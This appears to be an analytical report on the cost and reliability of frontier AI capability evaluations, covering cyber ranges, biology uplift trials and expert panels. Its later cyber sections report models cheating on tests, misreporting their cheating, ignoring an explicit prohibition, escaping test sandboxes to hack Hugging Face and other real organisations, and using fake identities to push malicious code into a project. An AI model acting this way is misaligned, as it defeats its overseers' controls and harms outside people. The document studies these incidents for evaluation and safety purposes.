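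The cost formula leaves out the cost of delay. If each week of delay costs d and the test holds up the release for T weeks, the full cost per model is F/n + v + dT. The last term is close to zero for an automated test that finishes overnight, but it could easily be larger than the other two combined for a trial that holds up a release. Spending more on the trial would help only if it made the trial shorter, and money can't shorten eight weeks of laboratory practice.

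In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (randomised controlled trial), the organiser therefore proposes separating large trials from individual releases. Companies would continue to run quick tests on each new model, and a trial about twice a year would check whether these tests are a good guide to what people can do in a laboratory. If governments or companies needed constant evidence, a trial could also run continuously, with new participants trying new models as they appeared.

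Testing several models in one trial would spread the cost, because most of a trial's cost is fixed. Once a team has a laboratory, tasks and participants, adding another model is straightforward. But measuring each model separately with the same precision requires more participants. In a trial where 75 people had only the internet, 75 had a model, and about 30% of each group succeeded, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 15 percentage points. If the second group were split equally between three models, the margin for each model would rise to about 21 points. Keeping it at 15 would take another 150 participants.

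A twice-yearly trial also allows some models to reach the public months before anyone has tested their effect on laboratory work. The organiser accepts this only where the company can tighten a model's safeguards after release and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. The plan wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't take back a model that anyone can download. It also wouldn't work if the possible harm were too great to accept for even a few months.

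Developers would have to prepare safeguards before they knew a trial's result. The organiser estimates that recent filters for CBRN questions took teams of engineers months to build. If a company started work only after a trial found significant uplift, it would have to either delay its next model or release it with hastily built safeguards. Early work might prove unnecessary, but it would give the company time to refine its filters so that they block fewer harmless scientific questions.

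Trials with experts will be harder still. To find out whether a model helps professional scientists design something new, a team has to recruit those scientists, define success for research nobody has done before, and supervise work that could be dangerous. If such a trial needed 150 virologists for eight weeks, it would require more than four times as many as SecureBio used for its human baseline and take up about 25 years of their combined working time. A developer might be able to afford their wages and still not find 150 virologists willing to leave their laboratories.

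### When the supply of experts cannot grow quickly

The supply of people with knowledge of biological weapons is inelastic, meaning that a large rise in pay produces only a small increase in the number available. A higher salary may persuade a few of them to postpone retirement.

Suppose ten such experts can each complete four assessments a year, and developers and governments want 60. If the experts can charge whatever they like, the price will rise until buyers give up on 20 of the assessments. The experts will earn more but still complete only 40. The buyers who give up will probably be nonprofits, universities and governments with fixed pay scales, even if their assessments would have been the most useful to the public.

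If the experts keep their prices the same, a queue will form instead. After a year, 20 assessments will be waiting, which is half a year's work. A developer that joins the queue three weeks before its release will not get an answer in time. It will have to book the experts before it knows when the model will be ready, release the model without their opinion, or ask someone less qualified.

Higher prices bring in more ordinary security testers fairly quickly, though prices may still rise in the meantime, as they did at the supplier that added an AI service. Developers may have to wait, as well as pay more, for the few people who can find new flaws in well-defended software.

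Regulators are badly placed to compete for scarce experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, told a 2025 conference that most EU member states were "almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paying companies. He also said that regulators needed "real experts" to oversee AI developers. He was discussing AI enforcement in general, but biology specialists are especially hard to replace.

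Public bodies also hire slowly. The European Commission expects about 40 temporary posts in its AI Office during 2027, according to *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), but it can postpone or cancel them depending on the EU budget. If a developer and the AI Office want the same scientist in January, the developer can make an offer before the office knows how many people it can employ.

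Buyers can make better use of experts by counting their hours as well as money. If a set of biology questions took 600 expert hours to write and five hours to interpret for each model, testing ten models would take 65 hours per model. That is about three times the 22 hours SecureBio's scientists spent questioning GPT-5.5. The questions would have to be used on about 35 models before they took fewer hours per model than the conversations did. But virologists without weapons knowledge could write most of the questions, leaving the few experts who have it free for conversations that nobody else could judge.

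## How far cyber results can be trusted

Other people can check whether an AI model broke into a test network. The model either retrieved the flag or didn't, so graders don't have to decide how much credit a half-right answer deserves. A second team with the same software and model can also rerun the test. A developer, a government and a sceptical competitor can therefore usually agree on whether a model passed, even if they disagree about what to do next.

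This advantage is much greater for successes than for failures. A success proves that the model can do the task at least sometimes, but a failure is weaker evidence because other testers may get better results from the same model. For example, GPT-6 Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets but defeated a hardened operating system in OpenAI's own tests.

A success rate measured over only a few attempts is imprecise. AISI ran a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of its two earlier cyber ranges. It reports that the model completed the attack on a corporate network six times and the attack on an industrial control system, which no model had completed before, three times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's true success rate on the corporate attack could plausibly be anywhere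 from 26% to 88%, and GPT-5.5's anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the ranking is uncertain even though Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often. Paying for more runs would settle it.

Few people can check a cyber result. A second team needs the developer's cooperation and a copy of the test, which the assessor may be withholding to keep the answers out of training data. Governments may make checking harder still. According to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for measuring advanced models' hacking skills. A classified test is unlikely to leak into training data, but the public cannot check its results.

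### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is the best example so far of what a checkable result can show. It simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately left a weak route for the model to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, says the aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit a way through a network its designers had tried to secure.

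AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), it worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI then tested three OpenAI models, with these results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
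|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The five-hour figure in many headlines comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. A typical run took almost three times as long.

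Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of how well GPT-6.2 Astra does against this network. A model with a 78% chance of success on each attempt would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate here is probably at least 78%. But all twelve runs were on the same network. Another hundred runs on it would make the estimate more precise without showing how the model would do against a different company.

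AISI also looked at how the models got in and found that both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen a model do in its ranges before. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both. Capturing a flag doesn't show whether an attack was original, so someone had to study what the models did and compare it with known methods. Zero Energy therefore combines a fact, that the models got through, with an expert opinion about how impressive the attack was.

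Several features of the test limit how far its results apply to real companies. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it measured the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and vets people who want fuller access to its cyber abilities. The network had automated security controls but no security team monitoring it. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network is harder to attack because it has fewer ways in, but easier because there is less to search.

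The most awkward limitation came from a configuration error, which gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the outer defences. Zero Energy therefore doesn't show that either Astra model could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with a foothold.

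The error doesn't explain the whole result, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol apparently had the same head start and still failed every time. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions, but the Astra models clearly improved on it in some way.

AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a pass doesn't measure how much more a model could have done. This is right for Zero Energy, but the result doesn't establish a minimum for what the models could do against a real company with a good security team, where they might have set off an alarm in the first hour.

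Thesis9 points out that AISI's staff spent five months building the network, not attacking it. Some press coverage contrasted those months with the model's five hours, as though people had needed them for the same task. A fair comparison would need skilled people to attack the same network from the same starting point. AISI could hire such people fairly easily, and their results would help it say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges, which it admits it can't yet do.

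### Checking a model's own judgement

A range has one goal, but a model that searches real software may report many flaws that vary widely in importance. Severity ratings, which usually run from low to critical, reflect both how much damage an attacker could do and how easily they could do it. When Mythos Preview began finding many previously unknown flaws, it also rated their severity, so Anthropic needed to know whether to trust those ratings.

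Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check the reports by hand. According to Anthropic's own write-up of the model, the contractors reviewed 198 reports, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of them and coming within one level of it on 98%.

This is good evidence, and Anthropic could hire people to produce it without much difficulty. Companies that run bug bounties already pay people to read reports from strangers and decide how serious each flaw is, and the contractors did the same job on reports written by an AI model. If the 198 reports were a random sample, the margin of error on the 89% would be only about four percentage points.

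However, the figure may overstate how accurate the model's ratings are, because the contractors worked for Anthropic and may have leaned towards the model's rating if they saw it before choosing their own. The figure also covers only the flaws that the model reported, so it doesn't measure how many it missed. Software maintainers can eventually check the work, because they have to fix the flaws and will probably complain about false reports.

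### What a simulated company leaves out

Before Zero Energy, AISI's ranges had even less protection. They had no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI didn't penalize models for setting off alerts. A model could try hundreds of clumsy approaches and get full marks if one worked.

A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. If an attack takes 20 steps and each has a 5% chance of alerting someone who stops it, the attack succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), even if the model makes no technical mistakes. With a 1% chance per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. In both cases, the model would score 100% on a range without defenders, so its score doesn't reflect how closely a company watches its network.

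Irregular scores evasion, the ability to avoid detection, separately from other skills. On Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If this pattern also holds on real networks, models are getting better at breaking in much faster than at hiding. A test range with no defenders would then overstate the danger to a bank with round-the-clock monitoring more than the danger to a small firm where nobody reads the security logs.

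Assessors could make their ranges more realistic by hiring people to defend them. Defenders shouldn't be hard to find, since many more people defend networks for a living than attack them. But assessors would have to pay them for every hour of a test that may last two days, and the runs would differ more from one another because people get tired and learn from earlier runs. An automated defender would behave more consistently, but a model might succeed by exploiting patterns in its behavior and then do badly against a person.

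### How quickly the tests wear out

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. About a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI. David Slater, who co-founded the AI red-teaming firm Armadin, says his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Constantin reports that by late 2025 his team considered those benchmarks "useless". Slater has a commercial interest in promoting AI hacking, but AISI's figures also show rapid progress.

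AISI expected the Zero Energy range to challenge models for longer. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models had easily completed it the first time the institute tested them. If AISI needs another five months to build a harder range, developers may meanwhile release several models that AISI can't distinguish by success rate alone.

The range still has some use. AISI can use it to compare models' speed and cost, which improved a great deal between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra even though both always succeeded. AISI also plans to test other developers' models on it, and some of those may fail. Evaluators can also build a better range from one that a model has beaten, for instance by fixing the weaknesses the model found.

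Cyber assessors can also refresh their tests with newly published software flaws. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing code that exploits known flaws. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the consultancy noze, notes that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have seen the older flaws discussed in its training data, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the perfect score was a poor guide to how Astra would handle newly published flaws.

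Researchers publish thousands of new software flaws every month, so test designers will not run out of material, and the answers to a fresh test are unlikely to be in any existing model's training data.

### Whether the model followed the rules

A model can also retrieve a flag in a way the designers didn't intend. For example, it may find the answer on the internet, which doesn't show that it can hack. AISI calls it cheating when a model goes outside a task's scope or breaks the task's rules to reach the goal, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

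AISI used a separate AI system to check the records of its cyber tests for cheating. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its rates as minimums because the monitoring system may have missed some cases. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI suspects that a developer's training methods matter more than the model's ability.

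When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was often no help either. Sometimes it didn't mention the shortcut, and sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

AISI therefore has people read the records of every capability test it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in a result it has reported. This checking makes its results more credible, but it takes more staff time than the automatic grading suggests. A program can spot a flag in a second, while a person may need hours to work out how the model got it. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that quick releases may leave outside evaluators too little time to check for it.

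A subtler problem arises when a model relies on memory, as happened when Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The model completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In another test, Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.

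A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed in the altered copy. Someone searching for a real unknown flaw can't do this, because the flaw is already in the original. The model broke no rule in this test, and in some runs it used the remembered code only to support a finding it had already made, so it would be wrong to treat 80% of its successes as false. But the score reflects both skill at finding flaws and familiarity with famous software, in unknown proportions.

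Irregular then ran separate tests in which it explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. An automatic grader that checked only the answers would have counted these as successes.

Cutting the internet connection doesn't help, because the model can still recall what it learned in training. Irregular has seen similar behaviour in closed models, so the problem isn't limited to one developer. Assessors can avoid much of it by paying programmers to write new software for each test and keeping that software private. This costs more than altering a free program, but many people have the skills to do it.

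### A small number of suppliers

Developers and governments buy many of their cyber tests from the same few firms. Irregular tests models for several of the largest AI companies and has worked with AISI on research into how much computing a fair cyber test needs. SpecterOps has a similar role for simulated networks. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, which the firm will also host, and quotes AISI thanking the firm for designing and building the ranges used in the institute's research on multi-step attacks.

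AISI's published results therefore depend partly on one company's idea of what a business network looks like. If SpecterOps tended to leave out some common defence, AISI would overestimate every model it tested on those ranges. The NCSC's review of Zero Energy makes this less likely, because the reviewers had no commercial interest in approving the design.

Sharing suppliers also has benefits. When Irregular gives two companies' models the same challenges, their scores can be compared, which wouldn't be possible if each company wrote its own. A supplier that works for several developers also learns from all of them which tests have stopped being useful. But a mistake at the supplier can affect all its clients at once, as happened in the summer of 2026.

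### The incidents of July and August 2026

OpenAI's incident became public first and involved no outside evaluator. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym with some of their safeguards off. The models had no direct internet access in the test environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in other software that OpenAI used and got out through it.

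The models then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity, and OpenAI's team separately noticed it internally. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. It shut down and locked away the prototype, which it had never planned to release.

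This was a failure of both containment and measurement. If nobody had noticed, OpenAI might have recorded stolen answers as solved challenges. But the episode is also some of the best evidence that test results carry over to real companies, because the models got through a working business's defences without seeing its source code. They were also caught, which a range without defenders could not have shown.

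In the next cases, Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had compromised real organisations during Irregular's tests. In one, a harmful software package that the model had published ran on 15 real systems, according to Martin. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Meta confirmed an incident of its own in early August.

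AISI disclosed its incident on 4 August. From 25 July it had been comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. It had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unapproved actions against real people or organisations across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

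In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that several attempts had come close to succeeding and had been stopped by people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

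Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, about 21% of the 43 runs in which AISI used that model. This rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used what it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI had also set up some of the tasks incorrectly, which led the model to conclude that no solution existed within the rules.

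### What outsourcing added

Within a few weeks of each other, OpenAI, a commercial contractor and the government institute AISI all lost control of models they were testing. Outsourcing can't be the basic cause, because OpenAI's incident happened in its own test environment. In all three cases, assessors gave capable, persistent models hard tasks with reduced safeguards and relied on precautions that were no longer good enough. AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as the models improved.

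The incidents also don't show which staffing arrangement is safest. OpenAI was testing a prototype that no outsider is known to have had, and its models had to break out of an isolated environment. Irregular's models used a connection that the contractor should have closed, and AISI's used one that the institute had opened on purpose. Irregular's mistake was the most basic, but three cases with different models and tasks are too few to rank the arrangements.

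Outsourcing spread a single fault across several clients. Irregular described the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Suppose three developers each run their own test environment, and each has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that all three have one in the same year is about one in 8,000. If all three use one supplier with a 5% chance of a fault, the chance is one in 20. The average number of developers affected each year is the same in both cases, but a fault at a shared supplier affects all three at once.

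Any evaluator with several clients can spread a fault in this way, whether or not it operates for profit. AISI is a public body, and its incident also involved models from two developers, because it tests both on the same ranges. A shared evaluator can also fix a fault for all its clients at once, and a specialist that learns from the experience may have a lower fault rate than each developer would have alone.

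Outsourcing also made it harder for the public to find out what had happened. OpenAI and AISI could each describe their own incident in full, but in Irregular's case each developer described only what its own models had done. Only Irregular could know whether there were other cases. When Martin asked whether any other clients had been affected, a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and the company couldn't go into further detail. Irregular did not answer a follow-up question about whether it was looking for more incidents.

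Contracts may have limited what Irregular could disclose, since clients often forbid suppliers to discuss their work. Irregular gave the investigation as its reason, not confidentiality, but it may have had both reasons, and outsiders couldn't tell. A developer that hires an evaluator could avoid this uncertainty by agreeing in advance that the evaluator may publish how many clients a serious fault affected, even if it can't name them.

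Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular for the open connection. Such misunderstandings are a risk whenever one organisation supplies the model and another builds the test, because each may assume that the other has checked the boundary between them. Neither good hackers on both sides nor the security industry's large workforce will prevent this if no particular person is responsible for the check.

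### How the organisations responded

Irregular paused the affected tests, notified the organisations its tests had reached and added safeguards. It told OpenAI that the faults were no longer active, and it is preparing a public guide to running cyber tests securely. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, the company called the field "emerging and deeply complex" and argued that the findings showed the need for rigorous testing. The argument is partly fair, since cautious tests with weaker models would not have revealed how far these models would go, but the open connection was Irregular's mistake rather than a discovery about AI.

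OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it works with outside testers. The review covers who approves internet access or weaker safeguards, how to monitor a test, when to stop it, and how quickly a tester must report a problem. Greenberg reports in *OpenAI Pauses AI Training Following Security Breaches* that OpenAI also slowed reinforcement training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its security.

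AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It had noticed the July incident through general security monitoring rather than monitoring designed for the test. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detecting such problems afterwards would not be enough. AISI committed to tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block a model's actions as they happen, and test designs that assume a model may go beyond its instructions.

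About two months later, the institute had made these changes with the NCSC's support and could resume most of its testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the work as a first phase. Meanwhile, AISI had built a simulation to look for the same kind of behaviour safely. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unapproved attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models.

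AISI kept internet access off throughout when it ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November. A configuration error gave the model too much access inside the simulation, which could have distorted the result but could not have put a real company at risk.

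## How far biological results can be trusted

The most important question in a biological assessment is whether a model's help would be enough for someone to build a weapon. Assessors can't test this directly because they would have to let someone build one. They instead use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, written plans and experiments with harmless materials, and experts judge how well each one indicates the real danger.

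In cyber assessments, a success is strong evidence and a failure is weak evidence, but biology is closer to the reverse. Epoch AI argues that a model that scores poorly on knowledge tests probably adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous because a model can know the right answers and still fail to guide a beginner through an experiment. The leading models now score highly, so most of the evidence about them is ambiguous.

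### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the better substitutes. Epoch AI compared it with the two other public tests that developers used most in 2025 and found it much more informative, because its questions cover practical problems that virologists learn to solve through experience. When SecureBio gave the test to GPT-5.5, the model scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken it, even though the experts could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities.

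The score is less exact than its reported margin of 0.3 percentage points. SecureBio's margin presumably reflects how much the result varied when the model took the same questions at least ten times. On a new set of 322 equally hard questions, the model could plausibly score five points higher or lower.

Changing the format can make a bigger difference. In its report on o3, OpenAI used an early version of the test with easier scoring, in which the model had to pick a single correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. Reed and colleagues point out that when SecureBio tested the two models with its harder scoring, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

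Refusals also make models hard to compare. On SecureBio's private test about dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 did better on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test. A model that refuses most questions may answer only the easier ones, so we can't tell from these scores which model knows more.

A good score also doesn't show that anyone can use the model's knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

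The newsletter *Novice Uplift?* gives the accuracy behind that multiple as about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Even with the models' help, the beginners got most of the answers wrong. Models alone often did better than beginners using them, which suggests that the beginners didn't know how to use them well or when to trust them. A trial with inexperienced users may therefore understate what a practised user could achieve with the same model.

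### Written exercises

A written exercise asks people for a whole plan instead of separate answers. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recruited PhD biologists with no background in weapons and gave them 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult, published virology task. Graders scored each procedure out of 96 and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the experiment.

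Six people had only the internet, ten had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its trained-in refusals. The Mythos group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Anthropic reports that the Mythos group did significantly better than the internet group. Mythos Preview also wrote five procedures by itself, which averaged 4.0 failures. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable, and the averages for the Mythos group and the model alone were both well above that. The best procedure from the Mythos group had two failures.

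These groups are small, so a few strong participants could shift a group's average. That may be why, in an earlier trial, ten people using the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 may also have been better at this task, or its users may have benefited from being able to spread their 16 hours over four days, when the later groups had three.

A written test also leaves out the feedback a real experiment would give. In a laboratory, someone would notice that a step had failed and could ask the model why, so they might recover from a mistake that the graders counted as fatal. But a person with perfect instructions can still spoil the experiment through poor technique. Anthropic acknowledges that a large gap remains between writing a procedure like this and carrying it out.

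In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. The outside graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to work. There was no internet-only group for comparison, so the graders had to estimate how much the model contributed.

Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, red team the model. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to rare insight from a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4.

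Anthropic would have taken ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, with a minimum of three people, as a sign that the model might have reached its upper biological threshold. This rule could miss a model that is dangerous in only one speciality. Suppose 12 experts cover six subjects, two per subject, and the model is world-class in one of them. Only two experts would have reason to give it a 4, but the rule requires that rating from four of them.

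Several of the experts found the model most helpful in the subjects they knew least about. One warned that this may be partly because they couldn't recognise its mistakes there. A small panel makes this problem worse, because each member has to judge more answers outside their own field.

Anthropic admits that its decisions increasingly depend on subjective judgement, because Mythos Preview does so well on many objectively scored tests. The company found it hard to be confident whether the model had passed even the lower biological threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training, but applied strong safeguards anyway.

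### Laboratory trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience volunteered, and they had to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. Five could use OpenAI's model o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

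Each volunteer had two attempts. Four of the five with AI finished, compared with three of the five without it. Chemical analysis found the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the other. This is almost no evidence of uplift, because the AI group would do at least this well in about half of such trials even if AI made no difference. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike.

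Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should focus on how people and models go wrong rather than on statistical significance. Their pilot partly supports this. In an early version, a model that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have, a mistake that a written test would probably never reveal. But a developer choosing safeguards also needs to know how large the effect is, and a study of ten people is too small to show that.

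Active Site's trial with 153 beginners is the largest public attempt to measure how much AI models help novices with biology lab work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in which participants used low-risk materials to do tasks that stand in for the main steps of making a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

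The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The P-value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about three-quarters of the time.

So few people succeeded in either group that the result doesn't rule out a benefit from AI. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

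More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so those results are more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five. The clearest difference was in keeping human cells alive and growing. 69% succeeded at this with AI and 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Still, the estimate suggests that the models of mid-2025 didn't make beginners several times more likely to succeed.

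Most forecasters had expected a bigger effect. Parry and colleagues asked three groups to predict the results before seeing them. The table gives the median forecasts for two of the groups and for all forecasters combined.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 8% | 16% |
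| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters were more accurate than biosecurity experts, and virologists were the least accurate. Only 17 virologists took part in the survey, so chance could explain some of the difference. But although the virologists know the work better than anyone else surveyed, they greatly overestimated what beginners could do even without AI. This is awkward for biological assessment, because developers rely on the same kind of expert to judge how much a model would help an attacker.

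Knowledge tests had also been misleading. METR notes that o3, one of the models in the trial, had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet beginners who could consult it for eight weeks were not measurably better at completing the whole sequence.

### Why the beginners struggled

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a tool. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a model that gives better answers may not help much.

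Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offer another explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio and RAND, November 2026). They read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose the right components and method before starting bench work. The original researchers had counted 56 people as requesting the right components, but many of them had requested several components and then used the wrong ones.

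By the new count, only 29 people used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 people are treated as able to succeed. The physical work was therefore less of an obstacle than it had seemed, and bad advice from the models was more of one. But the 29 may have been more careful than the others, in which case fewer than 41% of the others would succeed with better advice.

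Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The forecasters, who had seen the 2025 results but not this analysis, predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Another trial could show who is right, but until then a developer has to make decisions about current models using evidence from much older ones.

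Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The trial gives this view some support. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell task to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the beginners managed it without AI. But only about one in 15 of the internet group completed all three core tasks. The organisers had also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

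The trial could also understate the danger, because participants had 156 hours each and worked alone, whereas a determined attacker might continue for a year with several helpers. Nobody knows how far these differences offset one another, and a larger trial of the same kind wouldn't show this.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

Biological results require so much interpretation that it matters how many people have judged them independently. Agreement between five experts is more convincing than one expert's opinion, but less so if all five trained in the same laboratories and took part in the same earlier exercises, because they may share a mistaken assumption.

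Statisticians have a formula for this:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Averaging the opinions of n judges with unrelated errors reduces the variance of the error (a measure of its spread) to 1/n of one judge's. If the errors are correlated, averaging reduces the variance only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of one judge's. The effective number is the number of judges with unrelated errors who would achieve the same reduction.

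Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent judges. Twelve count as about 1.8, and even a thousand would count as slightly fewer than two. Three judges whose errors correlate at 0.1 count as 2.5. A developer can therefore gain more by finding three experts with different backgrounds than by asking another ten from the same circle.

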